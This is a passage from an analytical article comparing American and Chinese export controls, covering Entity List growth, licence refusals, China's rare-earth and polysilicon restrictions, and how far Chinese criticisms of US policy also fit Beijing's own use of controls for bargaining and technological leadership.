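| Use in bargaining | Allowed H20 sales and lifted limits on software and ethane as part of a deal on rare earths | Agreed to license rare earths in that deal; now extends suspensions two months at a time |

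American controls are much broader by these counts, and they have grown quickly. CSIS found that the United States added about 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List between 2014 and 2018, and 264 in 2024, many of them for helping Russia get around sanctions. Cui also cites BIS figures showing that the agency refused licences for $545 billion of exports to China from 2018 to 2023. That probably overstates the lost trade, since companies can apply to ship more than they would have sold.

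But the number of controlled items is a poor measure of the harm the controls can do. A carmaker that can't get magnets has to stop production, even if the missing licence is for only one metal. China's list of foreign entities has also grown since Cui wrote. MOFCOM added ten American companies in June 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026), and has since listed European ones.

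### Which Chinese charges apply to both governments?

The charge of overstretching national security also fits China. The October draft would restrict the technology for production lines that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year of polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels. MOFCOM cites the use of solar power in spacecraft and defence, but factories of that size mainly supply the civilian market. Cui told *Global Times* that the catalogue protects China's economic and technological interests. That is a more plausible reason for the solar controls and resembles the American aim of preserving leadership.

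Both governments also use controls to bargain. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a think tank under MOFCOM, described the latest suspension of the mineral limits as goodwill, and said in the same interview that the purpose of the controls was national security. Relaxing a control does not prove that it never had a security purpose. If selling H20s proved that Washington never feared Chinese AI, as some Chinese critics say, then China's suspension would prove that Beijing never had a security reason to withhold gallium. China kept its ban on sales to the American military while it relaxed the rest, which suggests that it takes at least the military danger seriously.

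China has written its own rules that bind companies in third countries, so it can no longer object in principle to long-arm jurisdiction. It can still object to the extent of the American rules, which have been in force for years and cover far more goods. China's complaint that the diffusion rule favoured America's friends is also weaker now, because MOFCOM has promised easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, for joint work such as training and sharing technology.

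Of the Chinese criticisms, the charge of containment is the one least weakened by China's own restrictions. The United States has said that it wants to impair China's ability to make advanced chips and to keep Chinese computing power below its own. No Chinese control has a comparable stated aim for American technology. China's limits on mineral exports hurt American manufacturers, but Beijing has mostly used them to get tariffs and export controls lifted, and it has relaxed them when Washington made concessions.

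China has also had fewer chances to restrict other countries' access to technology, since it leads in fewer technologies. In solar power, where it does lead, it now proposes to keep its best methods from leaving the country. CSIS expects China to use export controls more as it takes the lead in other technologies.
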